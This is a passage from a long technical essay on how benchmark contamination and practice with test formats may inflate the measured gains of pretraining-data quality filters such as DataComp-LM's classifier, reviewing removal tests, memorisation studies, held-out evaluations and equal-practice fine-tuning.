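A more direct test is to delete the overlapping text, train again and see whether the score falls. Li and colleagues flagged pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, then deleted the matching question and options. For MMLU they matched only the last sentence of each question, to catch copies with different formatting. This produced many false positives, so they probably also deleted some harmless text. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens of the cleaned corpus.

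Mizrahi and colleagues ran a similar check in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the study that introduced BETR. They searched for matching word sequences, following OpenAI's method for GPT-3, and compared models trained on BETR-selected text with and without the matches removed. BETR selects pages that resemble benchmark questions, so it should be at least as likely as any other filter to collect leaked copies.

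| Corpus | Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM's | MMLU | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| DataComp-LM's | HellaSwag | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| BETR's | BETR Core average | 62.5 | 62.3 |

Neither DataComp-LM score fell, and BETR lost 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues' removal test, described earlier, also found no clear effect.

The MMLU result is weaker than it looks because MMLU scores vary between runs. In Mizrahi and colleagues' repeated runs, the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If DataComp-LM's models vary as much, leaks could have added around two points to the MMLU score without the test showing it. HellaSwag scores vary much less, so the HellaSwag result rules out all but a very small benefit from the removed text.

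Comparing filters on cleaned data is more informative. Mizrahi and colleagues removed overlaps with the BETR Core tests from the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, then compared the filters on what was left. In their largest runs, DataComp-LM's classifier still raised the MMLU score from 54.6 with no filter to 63.1, and the ARC-Easy score from 77.8 to 81.4. Both tests have among the highest contamination rates in DataComp-LM's own corpus. Most of the classifier's advantage on them therefore doesn't depend on exact copies of the questions.

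### What a search for exact text misses

All these tests remove only what a string search can find. A web page might reword the invented question from earlier, "Which organ secretes insulin?", as "Insulin comes from which part of the body?" and give the same answer. The two versions share only the words "which" and "insulin", with no two consecutive words in common. A rule that looks for 13 matching words in a row would miss this copy. It would also miss the original if the page left out the answer options, because the question has only four words. Translations would escape the rule too. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reports that earlier research had shown that reworded or translated test items can also raise scores.

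Deleting the matching text can also leave hints. Li and colleagues removed the question and options but kept the rest of the page, so an explanation that the pancreas contains the cells that make insulin would have stayed. Whether this counts as a leak is debatable, since the same sentence in a biology textbook would be good training text.

Machine-written text makes the problem worse. Nemotron-CC includes up to five rewrites of its best pages. The quality classifier makes a page with a leaked question more likely to be kept, and the corpus may then contain the original question and five reworded versions. An exact search will find only the original. Mizrahi and colleagues did not decontaminate Nemotron-CC, because matching word sequences can't detect rephrased text. Their results on that crawl, where BETR's gains extended furthest to other tests, therefore lack the check they ran on DCLM-RefinedWeb.

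### Repetition and forgetting

A model that is trained on a test question once, early in training, may have forgotten it by the end. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, measured this by planting benchmark questions with their correct answers in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which trained on 210 billion tokens, mostly from DataComp-LM's corpus. Questions repeated four times raised measured accuracy by about one percentage point, and questions repeated 144 times raised it by 19. They spread the copies evenly through training and found that the model forgot much of what it had learned from them.

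When a filter concentrates leaked test questions in the training data, it matters most for questions that are already common on the web. If the filter increases the number of copies tenfold, a question that would have appeared 0.1 times on average still appears only once on average. A question that would have appeared 14 times now appears 140 times, and the effect could be large.

Godey and colleagues went much further with a set of models they named Garlic, deliberately mixing the test sets of common benchmarks into the data for the last stage of training. The table compares them with sister models trained on some benchmarks' training questions but not deliberately on the test sets. Scores are percentages, and each prompt included five worked examples.

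| Model size | Test | Without test sets | With test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | ARC-Challenge | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| 1.5 billion | HellaSwag | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| 8 billion | ARC-Challenge | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| 8 billion | HellaSwag | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| 8 billion | MMLU | 52.0 | 64.9 |
| 24 billion | ARC-Challenge | 55.9 | 70.9 |
| 24 billion | HellaSwag | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| 24 billion | MMLU | 52.2 | 79.8 |

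Godey and colleagues' smallest model gained almost nothing, while their largest gained 27.5 points on MMLU. Larger models are probably better at memorizing test items, though the share of test data may also have differed between sizes. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a 19-point effect in a model as small as Godey and colleagues' smallest, so size can't be the whole explanation. The two groups also presented the items differently and at different stages of training.

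Even the heavily contaminated models did not reach perfect scores. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a mix with 16% test data to match the average score of the similarly sized Qwen 2, and training at the higher ratios meant repeating the test sets hundreds of times. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorizing everything. When test data made up more than 75% of the mix, the model memorized the items, but its scores collapsed if the evaluation used even slightly different formatting.

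They also tried four benchmarks left out of the contaminated data. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4 to 56.3. Scores on the other three changed little. The gain on CareQA may come from medical facts in the leaked tests, or from practice at answering multiple-choice questions. Either way, a higher score on a test that wasn't leaked doesn't prove that the model's training data was clean.

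### Leaks that return after post-training

Filter comparisons usually test base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Later training can bring back the effect of a leak that seems to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim continued pretraining four small models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets (MBPP is a set of programming problems). The other version's data had no test items.

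The contaminated models' scores jumped when they read the test items, then gradually fell. After 25 billion tokens, their advantage over the uncontaminated models was close to zero. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards for correct ones (reinforcement learning). This training included no test items, but the contaminated versions again scored higher. The gaps were above two points in every case they report except the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

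After fine-tuning, the extra advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also gained somewhat on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which had not been leaked. The researchers took this as a sign of more general learning. GSM-Plus is weak evidence for that because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K's, so remembering the originals could help. HumanEval is better evidence. The error margins leave out variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of two to four points.

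This makes the removal tests less reassuring. Li et al. and Mizrahi et al. found no measurable loss in base models after removing leaked text. Kocyigit and Yildirim's base models also showed almost no effect, even though their training data included five copies of each test item. A developer who compares filters using base models may choose the right filter and still get inflated scores in the finished model.

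### Base models that write out the tests

Some recent models have clearly memorized entire tests. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, let the models keep writing after they had answered, and checked whether they produced other questions from the same test. A match counted only if the question, the correct answer, and any options or passage were identical to those in the test, apart from spacing and capitalization.

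Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and less than 0.1% of MMLU. When Qin and colleagues counted every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, dropping it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost 1.3 to 5.0 points. This penalty is harsh because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized.

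An ordinary web filter is unlikely to be the main cause of ERNIE's results. The model often produced the questions in the same order as the test set, and Qin and colleagues conclude that it had trained on the test set itself. A web page that lists a whole test would also preserve the order, so the order alone doesn't prove how the test got into the training data. But one such page would probably not be enough to make a model reproduce 96% of a benchmark word for word. The test must have appeared in the developers' data many times, or late in training, or both.

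About a quarter of MMLU's questions appear in DataComp-LM's corpus and around a tenth in single crawls, yet three of the four models recited 0.5% of the test or less. The models' training data is not public, so these figures can't be compared directly. The low recitation rate fits with the experiments on forgetting, in which a few copies left little trace. But a model can still benefit from a question it cannot recite, so a low rate doesn't show that leaks had no effect.

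### How much of a filter's lead could leaks explain?

For a rough upper estimate, suppose that 30% of the questions on every test have leaked, that DataComp-LM's classifier passes all of them while a rival filter passes none, and that the model reads each leaked question four times. By Bordt and Pawelczyk's measurement, that adds about one point on the leaked questions, so 0.3 points on each test, or 0.4 centered points if the tests have four options. The question-and-answer examples beat the GPT-3-like mix by 3.5 points on DCLM Core, so leaks would explain about a ninth of that lead. Even that estimate rests on assumptions that favor leaks as an explanation. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, for instance, have contamination rates of 0.0% in DataComp-LM's corpus, according to the monitor.

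Four readings per question is also too many for runs of that size. The HellaSwag matches appeared a median of 12 times in OLMo 2's data, most of which comes from DataComp-LM's 3.8 trillion tokens. The runs that compared positive examples used 138 billion tokens, about 1/28 of that corpus, so the model would have read a typical matched item less than once. A final training run on trillions of tokens would read it several times. Exact leaks therefore affect a developer's choice of filter less than they affect the score the developer later reports for the finished model.

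Other evidence suggests that a filter can do well without favoring test questions. Godey and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from each of four datasets. Text selected by their own classifier, which had not favored the planted items, did about as well as FineWeb-Edu on an average of five benchmarks, and both beat unfiltered text. However, the planted items came from other benchmarks. Their finished models also scored well below most models of similar size on MMLU and HellaSwag, though the filter may not be the cause, because they had made several other unusual choices in training.

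Li and colleagues also report that DataComp-LM's corpus, FineWeb-Edu and Dolma 1.7 (an earlier Allen Institute corpus) all overlap with MMLU by about the same amount. If so, leaked MMLU questions can't explain much of the difference between models trained on them. The finding fits poorly with the jump from 1% to 24% between the two OLMo corpora, but the two groups used different matching rules. Li and colleagues' rule also produced so many false positives that it could hide a real difference.

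Leaks could still decide a close comparison between filters. In DataComp-LM's main comparison, the fastText classifier led the runner-up by only one point, and a few tenths of a point from leaks would be a substantial part of that lead. Reworded copies of test questions could add more, and none of the removal tests covers them. The risk is greater for a developer who works with newer crawls and relies on one or two benchmarks. For example, on the 2025 crawl that contained 74.2% of GSM8K, a filter could win a comparison on that benchmark because it happened to keep a page with the leaked questions.

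## Testing a chosen filter on tasks that had no part in the choice

A developer who has picked a filter by benchmark score can check the choice by scoring the resulting model on other tests. This only helps if those tests are independent of the choice, and few commonly used tests are.

### When a test is independent

An independent test meets four conditions:

- The developer fixes the filter before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a poor result may lead them to change the filter and try again, and the test becomes part of the selection suite.
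- Nobody consulted the test while designing the filter. This includes the people whose work the developer inherited. Anyone who adopts DataComp-LM's classifier also adopts the choices that Li and colleagues made using DCLM Core.
- The questions are new or private, so they can't already be in the crawl.
- The test has different makers from the selection suite, and they drew on different sources. New HellaSwag questions taken from WikiHow would fail this condition.

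Developers often report a wider average next to the selection suite, and readers can easily mistake this average for an independent check. For example, the 53 tasks in DCLM Extended include the 22 in DCLM Core, so a 5-point gain confined to DCLM Core would still raise DCLM Extended by 5 × 22/53 ≈ 2.1 points. Looking only at the other 31 tasks removes the overlap, but Li and colleagues saw DCLM Extended scores while they were comparing filters, and the questions are public. The three image test sets that Gadre and colleagues kept secret for a year come closer to an independent check. BETR Noncore was held out for the filter aimed at BETR Core, so the reversal between the two suites was informative, but its questions are public too.

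### What OLMo 2 held back

The Allen Institute for AI is unusually open about which tests it uses during development. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) list MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Natural Questions (factual questions) and DROP (reading comprehension) as development tests for OLMo 2. They held back AGIEval (admission and qualification exams), GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder extension of MMLU) and TriviaQA until after the release. GSM8K was only partly held out, because they used 200 of its 1,319 questions to choose training data after finding that the model was bad at mathematics. They report the final score on the other 1,119.

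Walsh and colleagues conclude that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. Their clearest evidence comes from mid-training, the last part of pretraining, in which the model is trained on web text filtered more strictly, along with mathematics and instructions. The table shows how many points mid-training added to each average.

| Model size | Six development tests | Four held-out tests | Held-out tests without GSM8K |
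|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +9.5 | +15.5 | +7.1 |
| 7 billion | +7.2 | +14.1 | +4.3 |
| 13 billion | +7.4 | +12.3 | +3.8 |

GSM8K accounts for most of the held-out gain. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on it rose from 24.1 to 67.5 after the developers added GSM8K's training questions, and thousands of copies of them with different numbers, to its training data, so GSM8K is more of a development test than a held-out one. Scores on the other three held-out tests still rose, by half to three quarters as much as scores on the development tests. The comparison is rough, since a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another.

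GSM8K also affects how OLMo 2 compares with other models. The 7-billion-parameter model beats Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 1.2 points on the development average and by 1.0 on the held-out average, but its held-out lead comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scores 67.5 against Llama's 56.5. Llama scores higher on AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. Walsh and colleagues also point out that they can't know which tests the developers of other models consulted.

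We can learn little about filters from the held-out scores. Walsh and colleagues compared three ways of filtering the web text for mid-training, in mixes that were otherwise nearly the same. One used DataComp-LM's classifier alone, and the other two also required a minimum FineWeb-Edu score, 3 in one case and 2 in the other. The filter with the minimum of 2 scored 75.2 on a set of multiple-choice tests, against 73.5 for each of the others. It also had the highest score on MMLU, but not on tests with free answers. The team reports these comparisons only on development tests, so the rejected filters might have done just as well on held-out tests such as AGIEval or TriviaQA.

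### Olmo 3 and the order of models

For the next generation of models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) expanded the evaluation suite to 43 tasks, grouped by ability, in *Olmo 3*. They held out MMLU-Pro, LBPP (programming), DeepMind Math and BBH (a collection of reasoning tasks), and did not run the base models on them before release. GSM8K, previously held out, became a development test. This tends to happen to held-out tests as developers see the results and start working on the weaknesses they reveal.

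BBH may not have been fully held out either. Ettinger and colleagues judged candidate training mixes partly by fine-tuning a model trained on each one and then running the suite for finished models, which includes BBH.

The published scores cover 12 models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and 12 larger ones. A rank correlation calculated from these scores shows how closely the models' order on a group of development tests matches their order on the related held-out test. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

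| Development tests | Held-out test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Programming | LBPP | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | DeepMind Math | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The models' order on the development tests carries over well to science and programming but poorly to mathematics, where the correlation is 0.34. Leaving out the 8-billion-parameter GAPERON model raises that correlation to about 0.64, because the model came last of the 12 on the development tests but second on DeepMind Math.

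Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model ranked third on the mathematics development tests but eighth on DeepMind Math. Its developers had generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems of MATH, one of the development tests, so some of the model's advantage on the development tests may well be specific to them. The lower rank may also arise because DeepMind Math requires different skills. The model outscored its OLMo 2 predecessor by 13.0 points on the development tests and 7.5 on DeepMind Math, so at least some of the progress was general.

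These models differ in size, training length and much else, so their order is easier to preserve than that of similar filters. The only check for data mixtures is weaker. Ettinger and colleagues report results for three successive versions of their mid-training mix. The development average rose from 49.7 to 50.7 and then to 53.1. After fine-tuning, the averages on the suite for finished models were 35.2, 35.3 and 37.3. The order held, but the first gain shrank from 1.0 point to 0.1. The second suite wasn't held out, since the developers used it to assess the mixes.

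### New questions for an old test

Another approach is to write new questions for an existing benchmark such as GSM8K, whose test questions have been public for years. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, more than a thousand new problems written by people to resemble GSM8K. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solve the problems. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for some of the models with the largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k.

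| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

Many of the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, so the new problems were probably not much harder. Each drop has a standard error of about two points. Because the researchers tested many models, luck probably exaggerated the largest drops, but Yi's drop is more than four standard errors, which is too large for luck alone to explain.

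Ettinger and colleagues report a newer comparison of this kind using GSM Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. All 24 of their models scored lower on it than on GSM8K, by 13 to 28 points. Since every model dropped that much, the altered problems are probably harder, which makes it hard to tell how much of any one model's drop comes from having memorized the originals. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model dropped the most, even though its training data included GSM8K problems with changed numbers.

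New questions can still favor a model that was trained on their domain. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested models that forecast time series, such as traffic to Wikipedia pages, on data from after their stated training cutoffs. It found that having a domain in the pretraining corpus was associated with better performance on new data from that domain. The effect was modest (a rank-biserial correlation of −0.13, where 0 would mean no link), the evidence comes from one corpus and one domain, and these were not language models. But the same thing could happen with GSM1k, which closely imitates GSM8K. GSM1k is good for detecting memorized questions but much less good for detecting a filter that favors text written like GSM8K.

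All three studies compare finished models, which differ in far more than their filters, so they bear on the choice of filter only indirectly. To use GSM1k for that purpose, a developer would train models on filters A and B with the same recipe and calculate

(A's lead over B on GSM8K) − (A's lead over B on GSM1k).

If the new problems are slightly harder, both models lose points and most of the effect of the added difficulty cancels. A clearly positive result would suggest that part of A's lead depended on the old questions.

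### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would measure how much of each filter's gain carries over to tasks that meet all four conditions. It could run as follows:

1. The developer fixes about eight filters that differ widely, including no quality filter, a filter with no example texts, DataComp-LM's classifier and a filter aimed at the selection suite.
2. They train five models per filter, with different seeds but the same recipe.
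3. People outside the project write new tasks and keep them private until training is over.
4. The developer scores every model on both the selection suite and the new tasks.
5. They also train the unfiltered baseline with twice the computing, again with five seeds.

The extra baseline runs are there because points on different tests aren't comparable. Let G be a filter's gain on the selection suite and H its gain on the new tasks, both relative to the baseline. Let g and h be the gains on the same two sets from doubling the computing, which should improve the model in general. The share of the filter's gain that carries over is then

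share = (H / h) / (G / g).

Suppose a filter adds 3 points on the selection suite and 1 point on the new tasks, while doubling the training compute adds 2 points and 1 point. The filter's gain matches 1.5 doublings on the selection suite and one doubling on the new tasks, so two thirds of the gain, measured in doublings, carries over. This estimate assumes that extra compute doesn't itself favor one set of tests.

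With eight filters, the developer can plot H against G and use the slope of the best-fitting line in place of H/G. Noise in the scores makes this slope too low, because a lucky score on the selection suite looks like a gain that failed to carry over. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in scores, as estimated earlier for DataComp-LM's eight filters, the slope from one run per filter would be about a fifth too low. Averaging five runs per filter reduces this error to about 5%.

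### How many questions and how many runs

By the formula given earlier, a score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If two models answer separate sets of 1,000, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a one-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If b is the share of questions that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right, the standard error of A's lead is

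√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

The table applies this to a one-point lead. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Standard error with 1,000 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each model | 2.2 points | 37,700 |
| Same questions, models differ on 20% | 1.4 points | 15,700 |
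| Same questions, models differ on 10% | 1.0 points | 7,800 |

The 200 GSM8K questions that guided OLMo 2's mid-training are few enough that a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Walsh and colleagues describe one mix as slightly better at mathematics than another because it scored 52.0% against 46.5%, a difference of 11 questions.

Noise between training runs also limits what the experiment can detect. With the standard deviation of 0.6 points estimated earlier for DCLM Core, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.38 points. Detecting a one-point lead with 80% probability requires a standard error of about 0.36, so five runs per filter would not be enough even with unlimited questions. For a three-point lead, five runs per filter and about 2,000 shared questions would be enough if the models differ on 20% of them. The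 experiment is therefore practical for gaps like the 3.5 points between DataComp-LM's two best sets of positive examples, but much less so for the one-point gap between its two best filters at the 1B scale.

At that 1B scale, a run takes roughly 240 hours on an H100. Forty runs plus the five longer baseline runs would take about 12,000 H100 hours, less than the time for two runs at DataComp-LM's largest scale.

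Finding suitable tasks may be harder than paying for the runs. The tests that open projects hold out tend to be too difficult for small models. OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model scored 11.1% on MMLU-Pro after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, where guessing gives about 10%. The new tasks would have to be easier, or come with written answers so that the developer can score them in bits per byte, as Ettinger and colleagues do in their small experiments. Task writers should also avoid taking whatever material is easiest to find. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* warns that it probably comes from the well-published domains that pretraining corpora already contain.

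Some of the tasks should require free answers, to show whether a gain on multiple-choice tests carries over to another format, as it sometimes does. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) describes a fine-tuning corpus for medical models and reports the effects of removing parts of it. Removing the curated exam-style questions lowered the score on a test of open-ended clinical answers from 79.6 to 73.4. Removing questions based on clinical guidelines slightly raised exam accuracy, from 53.8% to 54.3%, and left the open-ended score essentially unchanged. These results concern fine-tuning rather than web filters, but they suggest that training on exam-like text can improve more than exam performance.

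## Separating ability from practice at the test

Testing a model on new questions can reveal that it memorized the old ones, but not that it has practised the type of question. In the earlier insulin example, a model may complete "The organ that secretes insulin is the" correctly and still pick (A) when it sees four lettered options, because it has rarely seen that layout. A second model that knows no more physiology, but has thousands of quiz pages in its corpus, will pick (B) even if no test item has leaked. It will have the same advantage on any new quiz with that layout.

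### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining corpus. They count choosing pretraining data by benchmark ablation as an implicit form. They don't regard any of this as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it. To correct for it, they give every model the same practice before comparing them.

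They applied it to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Before testing on MMLU, they fine-tuned each model for three passes on about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. Before GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). To measure the effect, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

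where A is accuracy, C the computing used in pretraining, c the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. They chose that date because developers' reports had begun to mention practices of this kind.

Before the fine-tuning, θ was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, but afterward it was small and not statistically significant on either test. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar practice. Models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K.

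The researchers also checked that the method removes an advantage they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. After they gave both groups further practice, the gap disappeared.

However, giving models equal practice can also remove real differences in ability. Someone who works through 600,000 mathematics problems learns mathematics as well as the style of the questions, and a model probably does too. Even if the newer models had been better at arithmetic, the older ones could have caught up during the fine-tuning. The GSM8K result therefore separates ability from practice less clearly than it seems to.

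### Knowledge or skill with lettered options

The evidence from multiple-choice tests is better because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the layout. The newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU when they were scored on the probability of each answer's text rather than its letter. When the researchers rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on the usual version of MMLU.

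Both layouts used the same questions, so a model that had memorized them would probably have done better in both. The newer models seem to have been better at picking a letter but no more knowledgeable.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" pretraining corpora may get much of their advantage from containing more text that resembles the test task. They name DataComp-LM's corpus because its classifier was trained on a popular set of instructions and answers. They did not test this, and their own result counts against the simplest version, in which the corpus gives models practice with lettered answers. Evaluators usually score small models on ARC and HellaSwag by the text of the answers, and practice with letters gave no visible lead under that scoring. A lead of 3.5 points on DCLM Core would have to come mostly from something else, either ability or a less obvious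 kind of practice, such as practice with the tests' subjects and vocabulary.

### Benchmarks that agree

If unequal practice distorts scores, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks, since a model may have practised for one test and not for another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after.

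They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

| Agreement (Kendall's τ) | Without practice | With equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
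| Natural Questions and the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

After practice, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with the amount of computing used in pretraining.

That last result may not hold for models that differ only in their filters. The 61 models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank a 14-billion-parameter model above one with 70 million. Differences in size and computing produced most of the agreement between rankings. Models in a filter comparison have the same size and the same amount of computing, so benchmarks might still rank them differently after practice.

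The method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no training data. This made the rankings much more similar on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests on which models had ranked quite differently. It didn't change the rankings where two tests already agreed.

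### What equal practice would cost a filter comparison

Neither Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used equal practice to compare filters. Both studies compare released models, which differ in much besides their training data. A developer could compare two filters by training one model on text selected by filter A and another on text selected by filter B, giving both the same short round of fine-tuning, and measuring A's lead before and after. If the lead disappeared, filter A would have supplied little that the fine-tuning couldn't.

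It would take little compute. Three passes over 30 million tokens come to 90 million, or 0.3% of the 28.8 billion tokens in a run at DataComp-LM's 1B scale. The mathematics practice would add about 2%.

Practice might also make MMLU usable with smaller models. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² training operations. Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples lowered that threshold to about 6 × 10²⁰. A DataComp-LM run at the 7B-1x scale takes roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the first threshold and fits with the near-guessing MMLU scores in the comparison of positive examples. After practice, even a 3B-1x run, at about 9 × 10²⁰, would be above the lower threshold. Both thresholds come from released models trained in various ways, so a developer would have to check them.

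### Instruction tuning after DataComp-LM's filter

Li and colleagues looked into a related worry, that instruction tuning might add less to a model trained on their filtered corpus. Their classifier was trained partly on the instructions in OpenHermes 2.5, so the corpus might already contain the practice that tuning normally supplies.

DataComp-LM fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter model on OpenHermes 2.5 and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for answer length, the model won about 14% of the comparisons. Mistral 7B, from another developer, won about 16% after fine-tuning on the same collection. DataComp-LM's model reached almost 17% when fine-tuned on a broader set of instructions.

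The filter doesn't seem to have spoiled the model for instruction tuning, since the tuned model came close to a respectable rival and better instructions still helped. But this is little evidence of why the filter scored best on DCLM Core, because Li and colleagues tuned no models from the rejected filters. Tuning the models from all four sets of positive examples in the same way could have shown whether the question-and-answer mixture kept its lead. Mistral isn't a substitute for those models, because its training data is secret and may contain plenty of instruction-like text.

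### A filter for good writing

Godey and colleagues instead chose text for their Gaperon models by linguistic quality, a measure unrelated to answering questions, partly to avoid specializing in benchmarks. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 web pages, half English and half French, as low, medium or high quality, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. On 10,000 test pages, its ratings matched Llama's 81% of the time, and it mistook high for low or low for high on about 1%.

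The finished models did poorly on English benchmarks. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six English and four French tests, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Training tokens | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon 8B | 4 trillion | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 trillion | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 4 trillion | 74.0 | 71.8 |

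To judge the models' writing, Godey and colleagues truncated 600 to 800 documents from each of four sources and had each model continue them. The sources were children's stories, French financial news, French book summaries, and arXiv abstracts from after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.3 70B then read the continuations in random order, graded them from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, and picked the best.

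Godey and colleagues present the win rates as charts rather than a table of margins. They report that the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon clearly beat models of similar size on both French sources, and that the judge also preferred it to OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 on the arXiv abstracts. The 24-billion-parameter version beat its OLMo 2 and EuroLLM counterparts on three of the four sources.

The French results are weak evidence for the filter, because French made up 24% to 39% of Gaperon's training text and far less of OLMo 2's. The arXiv result is more interesting because, as Godey and colleagues point out, benchmarks such as SciQ, PIQA and MMLU would have led them to expect Gaperon to do worse on scientific text. But the conflict is mostly with MMLU, since Gaperon scores 95.9 on SciQ without worked examples, slightly above Llama 3.1's 94.4, and PIQA is about everyday objects. A continuation of an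 abstract can also be well written but scientifically wrong.

The judge isn't independent of the filter either. One Llama model rated the pages used to train the filter, and a closely related model judged the continuations. Both ratings covered grammar and coherence. Training on text that a Llama model rates highly should produce a model whose writing a Llama model also rates highly, whether or not human readers would agree. Godey and colleagues report no human judgments of the continuations.

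Still, when Godey and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of test data into the last stage of training, the judge's grades for coherence, style and originality on the children's stories each fell by about half a point, even as benchmark scores rose. The grades for grammar hardly changed.

### Why Gaperon's scores were low

Godey and colleagues list several other possible causes for the low benchmark scores:

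- Their training program packed unrelated documents into the same sequence without stopping the model from looking across the boundaries, and it stored numbers at low precision throughout.
- They lacked the computing to test their filtering strategy thoroughly, and they changed the data mix several times during training.
- They may have added instruction-like text too early, or too little of it at the end.

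They doubt that these played a major role and believe the scores mostly reflect their design choices and limited computing. An appendix also reports a bug, found after training had started, that placed copies of the same document one after another.

Gaperon's weak benchmark scores are hard to attribute to its filter, because text chosen by its classifier had performed about as well as FineWeb-Edu in a small-scale test. The final corpus also included both, so Gaperon isn't a pure test of filtering for linguistic quality.

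On HellaSwag, OLMo 2's smallest model beats the 1.5-billion-parameter Gaperon by 18.6 points on questions taken from WikiHow, but by only 10.5 on those taken from video captions. Familiarity with how-to articles could explain why the lead is larger on the WikiHow questions, but not the 10.5-point lead on the video captions. Godey and colleagues note that stronger models may simply be better at the WikiHow questions.

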